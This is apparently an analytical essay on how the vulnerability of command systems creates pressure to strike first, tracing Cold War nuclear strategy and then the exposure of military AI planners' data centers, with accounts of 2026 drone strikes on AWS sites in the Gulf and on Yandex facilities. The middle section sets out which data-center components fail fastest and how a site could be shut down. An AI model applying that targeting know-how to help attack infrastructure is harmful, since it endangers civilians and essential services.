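# Vulnerable AI infrastructure and the pressure on automated military planners to strike first

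## The Cold War problem of exposed bombers and command posts

Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence to plan their operations. An automated planner is an AI system that generates, compares or recommends military courses of action, whether or not a human approves them. It runs on data centers, power supplies, chips and networks, all of which an enemy can attack. A state that expects to lose its planner in the first days of a war may have a reason to start the war while the planner still works, and its rival may have a reason to destroy the planner before that happens. The planner's exposure is not enough to create either reason. Its loss might do little harm, and even a serious loss is a reason to attack only if attacking first would leave the state better off than waiting. Cold War strategists worked through the same problem with nuclear bombers and missiles, and later with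 the headquarters that directed them.

Most of the vocabulary comes from their arguments. A first strike is the nuclear attack that opens an exchange, usually aimed at the other side's weapons. A second strike is the victim's retaliation with whatever survives the attack. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate effectively after absorbing an attack, and the first-strike advantage is how much better a side fares by attacking first than by letting the enemy do so. By the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union could each devastate the other, and many people believed that this alone kept the peace.

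### Wohlstetter's bombers

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the US Air Force funded, thought these people were wrong to count the bombs a country owned. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) instead counted the bombs that would survive a surprise attack.

Wohlstetter took an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that an attack on America would still be folly if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere had assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers stood at separate places, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, a bomber's chance of surviving an attack on that scale would be about one in a million.

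He was unimpressed by the usual remedies. Spreading bombers over more airfields would cost the defender more than it cost the attacker. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and one missile costing perhaps sixteen million could destroy it. Even allowing for missiles that fail or miss, the attacker would have a cost advantage of at least ten to one. Many people believed that a third of the American bomber force was kept in the air at any moment, but public testimony put the average at 31 flying hours a month, or about four percent of the time.

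Wohlstetter argued that a force had to meet six requirements to retaliate: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the air defenses, and destroy its target despite shelters. An attacker could study these requirements in advance and concentrate on the one the defender met least well. He therefore refused to treat any new weapon as the answer. The Polaris submarine, for example, was very good at surviving an attack but bad at receiving a decision, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centers.

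Bases near the Soviet Union were the most vulnerable. Wohlstetter estimated that the Soviets could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield on nearby bases as they could at intercontinental range, and with much less warning. The United States was arranging to put two new missiles, the Thor and the Jupiter, on such bases in Europe. He doubted that the missiles would survive long enough to retaliate. But they could hit Soviet forces quickly if launched first, and Soviet planners might reasonably conclude that this was their purpose.

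A force like that creates two incentives. The rival has a reason to destroy it early, because it is dangerous and easy to hit. The owner has a reason to use it before the rival can destroy it, which strategists came to call use-it-or-lose-it pressure. Wohlstetter wrote mainly about the rival's incentive, and he did not think exposure was enough to cause a war. In his account, deterrence depended on how Soviet leaders weighed the risk of attacking against the risk of holding back. Holding back might look very risky if they were losing a smaller war, facing revolt in Eastern Europe, or expecting an American attack.

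A state makes a preemptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to attack. It makes a preventive attack when no enemy attack is imminent, to avoid fighting later on worse terms. The mathematician John von Neumann argued for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. Field (2014) recounts in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* that von Neumann thought two rational, self-regarding nuclear powers were bound to fight, and that the United States should therefore attack at once. The idea had support well beyond the fringe, and Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both considered it seriously, but neither would approve an unprovoked surprise attack.

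### Schelling's burglar

Wohlstetter's attacker is calculating and sees an opening. The economist Thomas Schelling asked whether war could start even if neither side wanted to attack. He set out the problem in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), and returned to it in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960. In the book, he imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both men would be glad for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, and each further layer of suspicion gives both men another reason to fire.

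States are in the same position if a surprise attack gives an advantage. A temptation to strike that is too small by itself to make either government attack might grow as each side considers what the other fears. Schelling asked whether this could really happen between rational players or was only a figure of speech, and his answer is more complicated than the burglar story suggests.

In his first model, each side has some known chance of attacking without good reason, through error, accident or bad judgment. As long as both chances stay below a certain limit, each side takes the other's unreliability into account and still prefers peace, so the two chances don't compound into a larger one. Once either chance passes the limit, both sides attack for certain. The more a successful surprise attack is worth, the lower the limit is. A state can therefore make itself safer by visibly weakening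 its own ability to achieve surprise, and in some cases it should pay to improve its enemy's alarm system.

Schelling does find a gradual spiral once he adds warning systems. A more sensitive alarm detects more real attacks but also gives more false alarms, which can set off an attack by mistake. Each side sets its alarm's sensitivity according to the current danger of attack by the other. If one side makes its alarm more sensitive, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side reason to make its own more sensitive too. Depending on the circumstances, these adjustments may level off or keep escalating. Both sides would gain from agreeing to use less sensitive alarms, but they could hardly verify the agreement, because it depends partly on how long each government would wait to be sure it was under attack, which the other cannot observe.

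Schelling's solution was to protect the weapons. If each side is confident that its forces would survive an attack, and that it could not destroy the other's ability to strike back, neither has much reason to attack first or any need to react quickly to a doubtful alarm. This condition is called crisis stability. Neither side gains by attacking first in a crisis, and neither believes that the other would gain by doing so. The definition includes belief because a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain by attacking may act the same way as one that is right.

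*Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) shows that Schelling, who had trained as a macroeconomist, built his idea of stability from techniques he had used to model national income. Wohlstetter and others then adopted the idea to support basing policies they had already worked out. The claim that exposed forces invite war therefore entered strategy as a deduction from models, without a record of wars behind it, though this history doesn't refute the reasoning. Field goes further, arguing that strict reasoning about self-regarding players predicted a nuclear war that never came. The models show how a pressure to strike can arise, but they give little idea of how strong it is compared with everything that restrains a government.

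### Losing the command and keeping the weapons

A force that lost its automated planner would still have all its aircraft and missiles, so decapitation is a closer precedent than the loss of bombers. Strategists used that term for an attack that might destroy the means of directing the weapons while leaving most of the weapons alone, a fear that became prominent in the early 1980s.

In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, the physicist Ashton Carter (1985), later US Secretary of Defense, divided the command system at risk into four parts: command posts that keep leaders alive and informed, sensors that detect an attack, communications links that carry warnings in and orders out, and procedures for using it all. A retaliatory force needs all four, because surviving bombs are useless if nobody with authority knows what has happened or can reach the crews.

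Desmond Ball, a strategist at the Australian National University, gave the fullest explanation of why this chain is easier to break than the weapons are in a 1981 paper. Command facilities have to connect distant points on the globe, and according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Strategist calls limited nuclear war 'nonsense'*, he described them as generally "large, fixed, and soft". Radars and the big antennas that low-frequency radio requires cannot sit under a concrete lid as a missile can. Lin (1983), in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?*, a condensation of Ball's paper for an arms-control mailing list, reports that the American leadership had four fixed command centers, which were at least as vulnerable as missile silos. About a hundred transmitting stations on land and the few ground stations that controlled the satellites had no hardening against blast. The only American terminals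 of the hot line to Moscow were inside the command centers, so an attack on Washington would have cut the line just when both governments needed it.

Even before Ball's paper, *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*, a 1980 newspaper report, repeated claims that the Pentagon's command center had no specific protection against nuclear attack and that its underground alternate in Maryland might not survive a direct hit. Nuclear explosions also damage electronics at a distance. Carter wrote that a single burst a few hundred kilometers up could cover the entire United States with an electromagnetic pulse, a surge of radio energy that induces harmful voltages in cables and circuits. He added that engineers found its effects on complex equipment very hard to predict.

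Ball estimated, in Lin's summary, that an attack on the American command system would take about 2 percent of the Soviet Union's warheads. John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, wrote in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems* (Steinbruner 1986) that 1 to 5 percent of either superpower's arsenal could incapacitate the opponent's command system. He thought 1 percent was "likely enough", though individual weapons would probably survive in fairly substantial numbers. He did not show the calculation. Steinbruner was estimating what it would take to destroy coherent management, while Ball made the narrower claim that the United States could no longer carry out a coordinated and measured response. Ball did not claim that an order for simple retaliation would fail to get through.

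Massive retaliation requires very little of a command system, since one short message has to reach some of the forces once. By the 1980s, American doctrine called for strikes on particular targets at particular times, with pauses to see how the enemy responded, perhaps over weeks. Leaders therefore needed damage reports, two-way contact with field commanders, and a line to the enemy. Each new option used up some of the spare capacity that had served as insurance, until the doctrine could succeed only if most of the system worked. Losing its headquarters would therefore hurt a force that planned precise strikes more than one that planned massive retaliation.

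Carter illustrated the fragility with a hypothetical scenario. The Soviet Union launches a limited attack, American sensors measure it, and American leaders read its purpose correctly and order a proportionate reply. The forces carry out the order, and Soviet leaders understand the reply and stand down. If each step has a 10 percent chance of going wrong, the whole sequence succeeds only 43 percent of the time. Carter acknowledged that the 10 percent figure was arbitrary, but the example shows how quickly small chances of failure accumulate in a plan with many steps.

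Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, complained in his Brookings book *Strategic Command and Control* that strategists had spent twenty-five years comparing weapons and had neglected the vulnerable system meant to coordinate warning and response. Paul Bracken, who also wrote a book on nuclear command, worried about speed. He called the "shift from loose to tight coupling" the greatest change in nuclear forces in twenty years, in a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books. Coupling here means the links between the mechanisms of warning and those of response. Tight links protect forces against surprise but leave less time between an alarming signal and a military reaction.

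Ball and Steinbruner each explained how vulnerable command systems encourage early action. Ball considered a war that has already begun. Leaders who know they may soon lose their command facilities have a reason to use their weapons while they can still direct them, and to use many of them, because a second round may be impossible to organize. Steinbruner considered the crisis before a war. He wrote that both superpowers had to try to avoid war in a crisis, but also had to admit that a threat to the coherence of their forces gave them a powerful incentive to start the war if they judged they could no longer avoid the threat. A government can want peace until quite late and then abruptly reverse itself, which is why he thought deterrence might fail suddenly, at a point nobody could identify beforehand.

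### Launch on warning and bombers that turn back

If the enemy can destroy missiles or headquarters within half an hour, one answer is launch on warning, which means firing the missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. It was part of the American system for decades. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, lists it as one of three basic wartime contingencies for which the US nuclear posture is programmed.

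In principle this policy removes the reason to strike first in a crisis, because a government that can fire in time loses nothing by waiting for the enemy to move. But it would have little time to act. A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to travel between the superpowers, and one launched from a submarine off the coast could arrive within 10. Carter noted that in that interval the policy required near-perfect confidence in the sensors, qualified leaders on hand, and rapid transmission of the order. In the summer of 1980, a faulty component at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado generated false warnings of a Soviet missile attack. Officers recognized them as false because the data changed erratically and there was no crisis at the time. Carter worried about a less obvious fault occurring when tensions were higher.

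As early as 1969, Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote that launch on warning was technically feasible, but he feared what would follow from a false alarm or a small or accidental Soviet attack. Science for the People's *Launch On Warning* adds that even supporters conceded that nobody could make it absolutely reliable. Launch on warning meant that leaders no longer had to decide early in a crisis, but they had to decide within minutes of an alarm, based on machine warnings.

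Under the procedure that Wohlstetter called fail-safe, bombers took off on a serious but uncertain warning, flew to a set point, and turned back unless they received a direct order to go on. If the radio failed, they came home. This protected the bombers from destruction on the ground without committing the government to an attack. Missiles can't be used this way because nobody can reliably recall them. Fail-safe could still create the danger in Schelling's burglar example, where each side may shoot because it fears the other is about to. Wilson recounts that when the head of the Strategic Air Command explained the procedure to the National Security Council in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake the flights for a real attack and respond to it.

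### Authority given in advance

Predelegation is authority to use force that leaders give in advance to subordinates or machines, in case an enemy cuts the leaders off. It reduces the motive for decapitation, because an enemy gains less by killing the president if doing so doesn't prevent retaliation. A president who knows this has less reason to hurry. Declassified documents show that Eisenhower approved such arrangements in the late 1950s, allowing certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack was under way and they could not reach him in time. Kennedy and Johnson kept versions of the policy.

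Steinbruner's analysis centers on the tension between negative and positive control of nuclear weapons. Negative control means preventing anyone from using a weapon without authority. Positive control means ensuring that authorized orders go out and that crews carry them out. Negative control dominates in peacetime, but a military that kept that balance in a severe crisis could be defeated by the destruction of its central command. As a crisis deepens, commanders therefore shift toward positive control, partly through formal alert procedures and partly through many local adjustments that nobody at the top fully oversees.

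Steinbruner gave examples of how much can escape top leaders' oversight even when they try hard to maintain it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the US Navy ran extensive operations against Soviet submarines under its own rules of engagement, without the advance knowledge of the committee managing the crisis in Washington. Neither episode involved predelegated nuclear authority, but they suggest how officers who held it might have acted on a partial view of events. Blair and Weiner (2020) warned that a president who authorizes one limited nuclear strike may unintentionally authorize others.

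Predelegation eased the pressure on the leadership by passing the decision to people with less information. Bracken compared the political command center to a safety catch, because its main function in a crisis was to keep the many other triggers from firing. On this view, an attacker who destroys the center removes the one authority that could hold the forces back or later order them to stop. That risk should deter a calculating enemy, but it offers little protection if an accident silences the center.

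### Command posts in the air

Aircraft could keep the leadership alive without delegating its authority to others. The US Air Force maintained a small fleet of modified Boeing 747s, the National Emergency Airborne Command Posts, with communications equipment, receivers for warning data, and seats for the president's party. Soviet forces of the time could not target such a plane in flight, but it was an easy target on the runway. A missile from a nearby submarine could arrive in 10 minutes or less, and the crew needed several of those minutes to board, start the engines, taxi and take off. Carter reports that the Strategic Air Command therefore kept another command aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, in the air at all hours from 1961, with a general on board.

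This response relieved some of the pressure. With a general always aloft, an attacker couldn't be sure that a surprise strike on Washington would prevent American retaliation, and leaders on the ground didn't have to act on the first alarm for fear that no one could give the order later. But the aircraft needed fuel and somewhere to land. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Ball estimated that they would remain useful for about three days, because of crew fatigue, depleted engine oil and the probable destruction of airfields. Radioactive clouds and dust in the engines might shorten that. A president on board would have felt use-it-or-lose-it pressure again, over hours or days.

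Limited floor space on the planes also restricted communications and information processing. According to Lin's condensation of Ball, this meant that leaders would have poorer information and wait longer for new options, at a time when they would have less time to decide. An airborne staff could transmit a prepared order well enough but would have had more trouble working out a new plan if the war took an unexpected turn, so the aircraft preserved the authority to retaliate much better than the ability to plan.

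### Perimeter

The Soviet Union went further than the United States in preparing for the death of its leaders. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985 and which Western writers often call Dead Hand, was designed to send a launch order to the missiles after an attack had destroyed the high command. By most accounts, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. It would then monitor sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If explosions had occurred and the high command was silent, launch authority would pass to a small duty crew in a deeply buried bunker. The crew could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast the order to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but these accounts agree that the working system left the final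 decision to people.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it reduced the pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. In his view, a leader without such a system must either fire at once or risk losing any ability to respond. With Perimeter, the leader can switch the system on and wait, because retaliation no longer depends on his survival. If the warning proves false, he has not launched an attack. Launch on warning, by contrast, requires him to decide before the evidence is in.

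The argument is a good one as far as Soviet leaders are concerned, but it leaves two problems. The first is that Western readers learned of Perimeter only in 1993, when Blair described it publicly. Until then it may have reassured Soviet leaders, but it could hardly weaken any temptation in Washington to attack the Soviet command, because an American planner who had never heard of it could not take it into account. The second is that the decision had again moved to a handful of officers underground who would know very little. They would have to infer a nuclear war from sensor readings and a dead communications line, which could have failed for other reasons.

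### Was decapitation a realistic danger?

Many officials believed that money could fix the problem. In October 1981 the Reagan administration announced a five-year, $18 billion program to strengthen command and control, expecting that a repaired system could direct even a graduated nuclear war. Ball answered that hardening would leave the system fundamentally vulnerable, and that the Soviets could offset American improvements at relatively little expense.

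Carter's view fell between these two. He remarked that analysts had explained the problem "in lurid detail", even suggesting that the United States was a paper tiger that could not retaliate at all, but had offered much less advice on making such outcomes improbable. His main reason for calm was that submarines at sea could survive without quick warning and did not need a quick order, so a delay of hours or days in reaching them would not disarm the country. He found no fundamental reason why the links to submarines after an attack should be less reliable than the links to land-based missiles. He also thought that a president would probably want a limited response only if the attack had itself been limited and much of the command system still worked.

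Decapitation also has a drawback for the attacker. Official American policy was to end a nuclear war on favorable terms, but American military leaders had suggested that they might attack the Soviet leadership. Carter asked who would then be left in Moscow to negotiate those terms.

These objections are strong against the idea that a few dozen warheads could bring victory, but weaker against the idea that leaders might be frightened into acting early, which requires only that they fear the loss. Carter's remedy was to make disruption of the command system difficult, slow, costly and "above all uncertain to the adversary". Wohlstetter had warned in 1958 against relying too much on that kind of uncertainty. The attacker chooses the hour and knows the accuracy of his own missiles, so he may not share the defender's doubts. The incentive Steinbruner described arises only when leaders judge that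 they can no longer avoid the threat. Uncertain odds give a government strong reason not to attack while it can still have peace. Once it has concluded that an attack is coming anyway, a strike at the enemy's command only has to offer better prospects than waiting.

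## What an automated planner runs on, and how it can be put out of action

Automated planners usually run on machines far from the officers who use them. US forces have used Claude, an AI model from the company Anthropic, for intelligence analysis and operational support in Venezuela and Iran. An essay from Georgia Tech explains that a service member's question to Claude usually goes to a secure cloud that Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs for secret government data and software, often far from the plane or ship that needs the tool. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense research institute RUSI, gives two more examples. AWS hosts the Maven Smart System, which American staffs use to combine intelligence and pick targets. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, runs on the public cloud, meaning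 shared data centers where a company rents computing to many customers.

An automated planner in a data center needs everything that Carter's nuclear command system needed, plus a great deal of electricity, constant cooling, and chips that only a few factories can make. Damage to a cable affects a headquarters within seconds, while damage to a chip factory may take a year to affect it. Only damage that takes effect quickly can pressure a government to act fast in a crisis.

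### From the sensor to the headquarters

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films enemy engineers bringing bridging equipment up to a river. The drone sends its video by radio to a ground station or a satellite, and fiber-optic cable carries it to a data center. Software there picks out the vehicles, works out their coordinates and adds them to a database that also holds the positions, fuel and ammunition of friendly units.

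At a headquarters some distance away, a staff officer asks for three ways to stop the crossing before morning. The request travels to the data center, where a program gathers the relevant records and passes them to the model. The servers then run the trained model to get an answer, a step called inference. They use specialized chips, mostly graphics processors like those Nvidia designs. An answer may take seconds, or much longer if the planner compares many options. The options go back to the headquarters, where the staff amend one and send orders to an artillery battery over another set of links.

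The officer's question and the planner's answer are text and coordinates, which fit through a narrow satellite or radio channel, but the drone's video needs far more capacity. If an enemy jams or cuts the high-capacity links and leaves the narrow ones, the headquarters can still reach its planner, but the planner is working from old information. It keeps producing plans, which may give no sign that the bridging column moved two hours ago. The staff would therefore take much longer to notice this failure than a complete loss of connection.

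Networks cope well with single cable cuts. If a second route exists, traffic moves to it within seconds or minutes. A crew that can reach a broken land cable can usually splice it within hours or days, but undersea cables need a repair ship and often take weeks, or longer if nobody will send a ship into a war zone. Connor Martin reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that Iran's security chief warned in October 2026 that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed.

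### How quickly each part fails

The times in the table below are typical engineering values. Nobody has published measurements for a military planner, and repair under fire would take longer.

| Part | How it can fail | How soon planning suffers | Time to repair or replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data links | Jamming, cut fiber, a destroyed ground station | At once, for users without a second route | Minutes to reroute; hours to days for a land cable; weeks for an undersea cable |
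| Grid power | Strikes on substations, transformers or lines | Not at all while backup power holds | Hours to days for a line; a year or more for a large transformer if there is no spare |
| Backup power | Damaged generators, an emergency shutdown, no fuel deliveries | Within minutes if the generators don't run; after one to several days if only the fuel runs out | Hours to refuel; months for a new large generator |
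| Cooling | Loss of chillers, pumps, water, or the power that drives them | Within minutes | Hours to days for pumps and pipes; months for large chillers |
| Servers and storage | Blast, fire, water, soot, sabotage by software | At once, unless another site takes over | Minutes to days to restart elsewhere; months for new machines |
| Replacement chips | Blockade, export controls, shortage | Over months or years, as working machines fail | Months; possibly years under sanctions |
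| Chip factories | Destruction of the plant, or of its power and supplies | After many months at the earliest | Three to five years for a new plant |

When the grid fails, batteries power the site for some minutes while diesel generators start. On-site tanks commonly hold enough fuel for a day or several days, after which the site depends on tanker trucks. An attack on the substation alone would therefore leave the site running for the first day or so. To shut it down, an attacker would also have to cut off the fuel or damage the generators.

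A cooling failure leaves less time. A rack of current AI servers can draw more than 100 kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. If the coolant stops moving, temperatures climb within minutes and the servers shut down automatically to avoid damage. Chillers and generators tend to be outdoors or on the roof, so a small warhead can stop the servers without hitting the server hall.

The data center is an easy target in any case, at least as large, fixed and soft as the command facilities that worried Ball. Martin puts the historical average size of data centers at about 100,000 square feet, and those that train and run the most advanced AI can be much bigger. Most stand above ground. He contrasts them with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October 2026, because bombers can leave when threatened. In *Iran’s revenge*, a report for the Associated Press, Chan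 (2026) notes that AWS protects its sites with guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which keep out intruders but cannot stop missiles.

Losing the factories that make chips, known as fabs, would weaken an automated planner slowly. Most of the leading AI chips come from fabs in Taiwan, and a war there might end the supply for years, but chips already in servers would keep working. If, for illustration, a tenth of an army's working chips failed each year and none were replaced, 90 percent would still work after one year and 81 percent after two. The headquarters would notice no difference in the first week of the war. A government might count the loss of a fab among its reasons for a preventive attack if it thought its rival could keep adding machines while its own wore out. But it would have months to decide, and no reason to act within hours.

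A sudden failure creates time pressure only if it also lasts. A cut that the network routes around in a minute does almost no harm. The danger is that a planner stops on the first day and stays down through the weeks in which the war is decided. A state is vulnerable to this if all its planning runs at one site, or at several sites that the same attack can reach.

### Losing the machines without losing the model

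Training a large model takes thousands or tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Running it takes far fewer. A large model fits in one rack, sometimes in a single server, and a modest number of racks could serve a sizable staff. Destroying a state's training cluster delays its next model, but the current one keeps working wherever it is installed. In this respect, losing a training cluster in a war of a few weeks is like losing a chip fab. Many sites both train and run models, however, so one strike may disrupt both.

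The model itself consists of its weights, the numbers that training produced. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second line in under fifteen minutes. A state that keeps a copy at a second site with suitable chips can lose a whole data center and still have its planner. A spy who copies the weights gains the planner for his own side without depriving the owner of it.

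Data is harder to keep safe than weights because it changes. A month-old copy of the weights is as good as the original unless the model has been retrained since, but a day-old copy of troop positions may do more harm than having none. The second site therefore needs a continuous feed from the first, or directly from the sensors, over the same links the enemy is trying to cut. Data can also be lost while the machines survive. According to Georgia Tech, Ukrainian hackers destroyed the data in a Russian data center with military ties in 2024, without any physical attack.

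Secrecy limits where a copy of a military planner can go. Researchers at the legal journal Just Security, quoted in the Georgia Tech essay, noted that the United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data inside the country or on Defense Department bases, and that moving any of it to Amazon's Gulf sites would need special authorization. If its data center burns, a military planner can move only to machines that already have clearance, the right chips and spare capacity, whereas a commercial customer can move to any other region the provider offers.

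### The Gulf, from 1 March 2026

Until 2026 most of this was speculation, because no country had deliberately attacked commercial data centers in wartime. At the end of February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. Before dawn on 1 March, its Shahed drones struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it, though Iran may not have been aiming at the site.

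AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from the fire-suppression systems. About 60 of its services in the region were affected, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. While putting out the fires, local fire departments shut off both the mains power and the backup generators meant to keep the sites running in an emergency.

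The attack also exposed a weakness in how cloud companies plan for failure. AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, groups of data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections, so that customers can spread their work across them. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told Chan that the loss of one data center would normally matter little, because others in the same zone take over, but that losing several could leave too little capacity for all the work. The zones lie within 100 kilometers of each other, since data has to pass between them quickly. The zones are sensible protection against accidents. If an accident had one chance in a thousand of disabling any given zone in a given week, and the accidents were independent, all three zones would fail together about once in a billion weeks. Enemy drone strikes aren't independent, and on the first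 morning they hit two of the three Emirati zones.

The Financial Times reported another drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April, and in the same month AWS lost a second zone in the country, which took the whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September AWS said in two notices that it could not restore data and resources that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes both. AWS wrote that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (an AZ is an availability zone). It was still working on the other two Emirati zones, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

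After the first strikes, AWS began urging customers to move to other regions. Most did so before the Bahrain region went down in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report. They had about a month between the first warning and the final loss. An armed force whose planner survived the first attack might use such an interval to move it elsewhere, but it couldn't count on getting one.

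Iran's Revolutionary Guard told state media that it had attacked the sites to find out what part they played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. About ten days after the first strikes, an Iranian news agency published a list of American companies' offices and infrastructure as legitimate targets. The RUSI analysis questions whether this was Iran's only reason. It calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites, since cloud companies don't publish who their customers are or where each customer's work runs. Iran would also have had reason to frighten investors, hurt American technology companies and disrupt daily life, and the strikes did interrupt banking and payments. The Georgia Tech essay notes that Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the two countries, and that only a small share of those that reached civilian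 targets, including airports and hotels, hit data centers. Some data centers may have been hit simply because they were easy targets.

On 11 March a missile also struck a Tehran data center belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, the Jerusalem Post reported. American or Israeli forces apparently fired it, though nobody has shown that they meant it as a response to the AWS strikes. On 31 March Iranian state media threatened a longer list of American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Palantir, and two days later claimed a strike on an Oracle data center in Dubai. The Emirates began to revise their plans for a large AI campus.

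### Kyiv and then Yandex

In September the same kind of attack appeared in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Russia struck first, destroying the Kyiv data center of MiroHost, a Ukrainian web-hosting company, on 23 September. The company's president drove there and saw a column of black smoke, according to Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Scientific American article in Ukrainian translation. Only about one customer in twenty was affected, because MiroHost had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to replace what it lost.

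Others had prepared less well. By 8 October Russian forces had hit at least eight major data centers in Kyiv and caused widespread internet blackouts, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026). The Russian defense ministry justified nearly every strike by saying that the target had a military use. *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), from the Russian technology news site CNews, repeats the ministry's claims that the De Novo data center processed intelligence for the Ukrainian army, that the New-Telco site exchanged internet traffic for the Ukrainian defense ministry, and that United DC carried the intelligence services' international communications. It offers no evidence for these claims.

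On 8 October, Ukrainian drones set fire to a Yandex data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. Yandex is Russia's largest technology company and runs the country's main search engine, along with maps, taxis, payments and a cloud business. The strike was the first confirmed on Russian data infrastructure since the invasion of 2022. Drones hit a second Yandex site in the Kaluga region the next day and a third in Vladimir on 11 October. Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely, and Kaluga lost part of its equipment. Benson (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that Kyiv called the attacks retaliation for Russia's.

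Yandex kept its three supercomputers at two of these sites. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* gives their peak capacities as 29.42 petaflops for Chervonenkis and 20.03 for Lyapunov, both at Sasovo, and 20.64 for Galushkin, at Vladimir. A petaflop is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second. Yandex used the machines to run its services and to train language models, so the strikes hit sites used for both inference and training.

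Computing specialists told the Russian science outlet T-invariant that all three machines had probably been badly damaged, because cooling systems that draw in outside air could have carried soot into the electronics. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), which republished the article, says that cleaning could take months and that replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years. Then on 26 October Yandex announced that none of the three had been damaged and that it had moved them to other sites. Yandex has an interest in saying so, and no outside inspection has confirmed the claim.

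*Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that Yandex described what its three supercomputers would do once they were back online. By then, two had been out of use for up to eighteen days and the third for up to fifteen. If Yandex is telling the truth, every chip was intact, but the computers had lost the building around them, with its power and cooling. In the short term, a drone that wrecks a transformer yard can therefore do as much to a planner as one that wrecks the servers. The owner may not be able to prove to anyone, including his own government, which of the two has happened.

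The rest of Yandex's recovery is the best public record of how a large operator restores service after such an attack. On 12 October its cloud was still in emergency mode, with some computing capacity available and limits on how much more a customer could request. By then Yandex had arranged with three rival providers to transfer affected customers faster, as The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports. By 23 October its engineers had restored access to 90.47 percent of customer data and opened a new site, according to *«Яндекс» сообщил о сохранности суперкомпьютеров после атак ВСУ* (2026) in the business daily Ведомости. By 10 November, 33 days after the first strike, the figure had reached about 97 percent.

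The last 2.84 percent of the data is permanently lost. Yandex blamed damaged equipment and customers who had made no backups, and said that users of its own backup tools had lost nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. The data that AWS had been unable to recover in the Gulf was likewise data that customers had kept in only one place.

Hardware takes longer to restore than data. The sites that Ukraine hit in October held roughly 11 percent of Russia's data-center capacity, and Kommersant reported that full repair could take up to six months (The Moscow Times, *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes*, 2026). People in the industry told Kommersant that buying many servers before the end of the year would be almost impossible. Chip manufacturing and export controls matter here because the supercomputers run on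 Nvidia A100s, an American design that Russia cannot easily replace. If the soot had reached the chips, the outage might have lasted years instead of weeks.

In addition to Yandex, Ukrainian drones hit sites belonging to the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the social network VK in October, as well as a finance ministry data center at Gorodets, east of Moscow, that reportedly holds tax databases. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center* describes the Gorodets site as one of the tax service's two main centers, which are in different places so that each can support the other.

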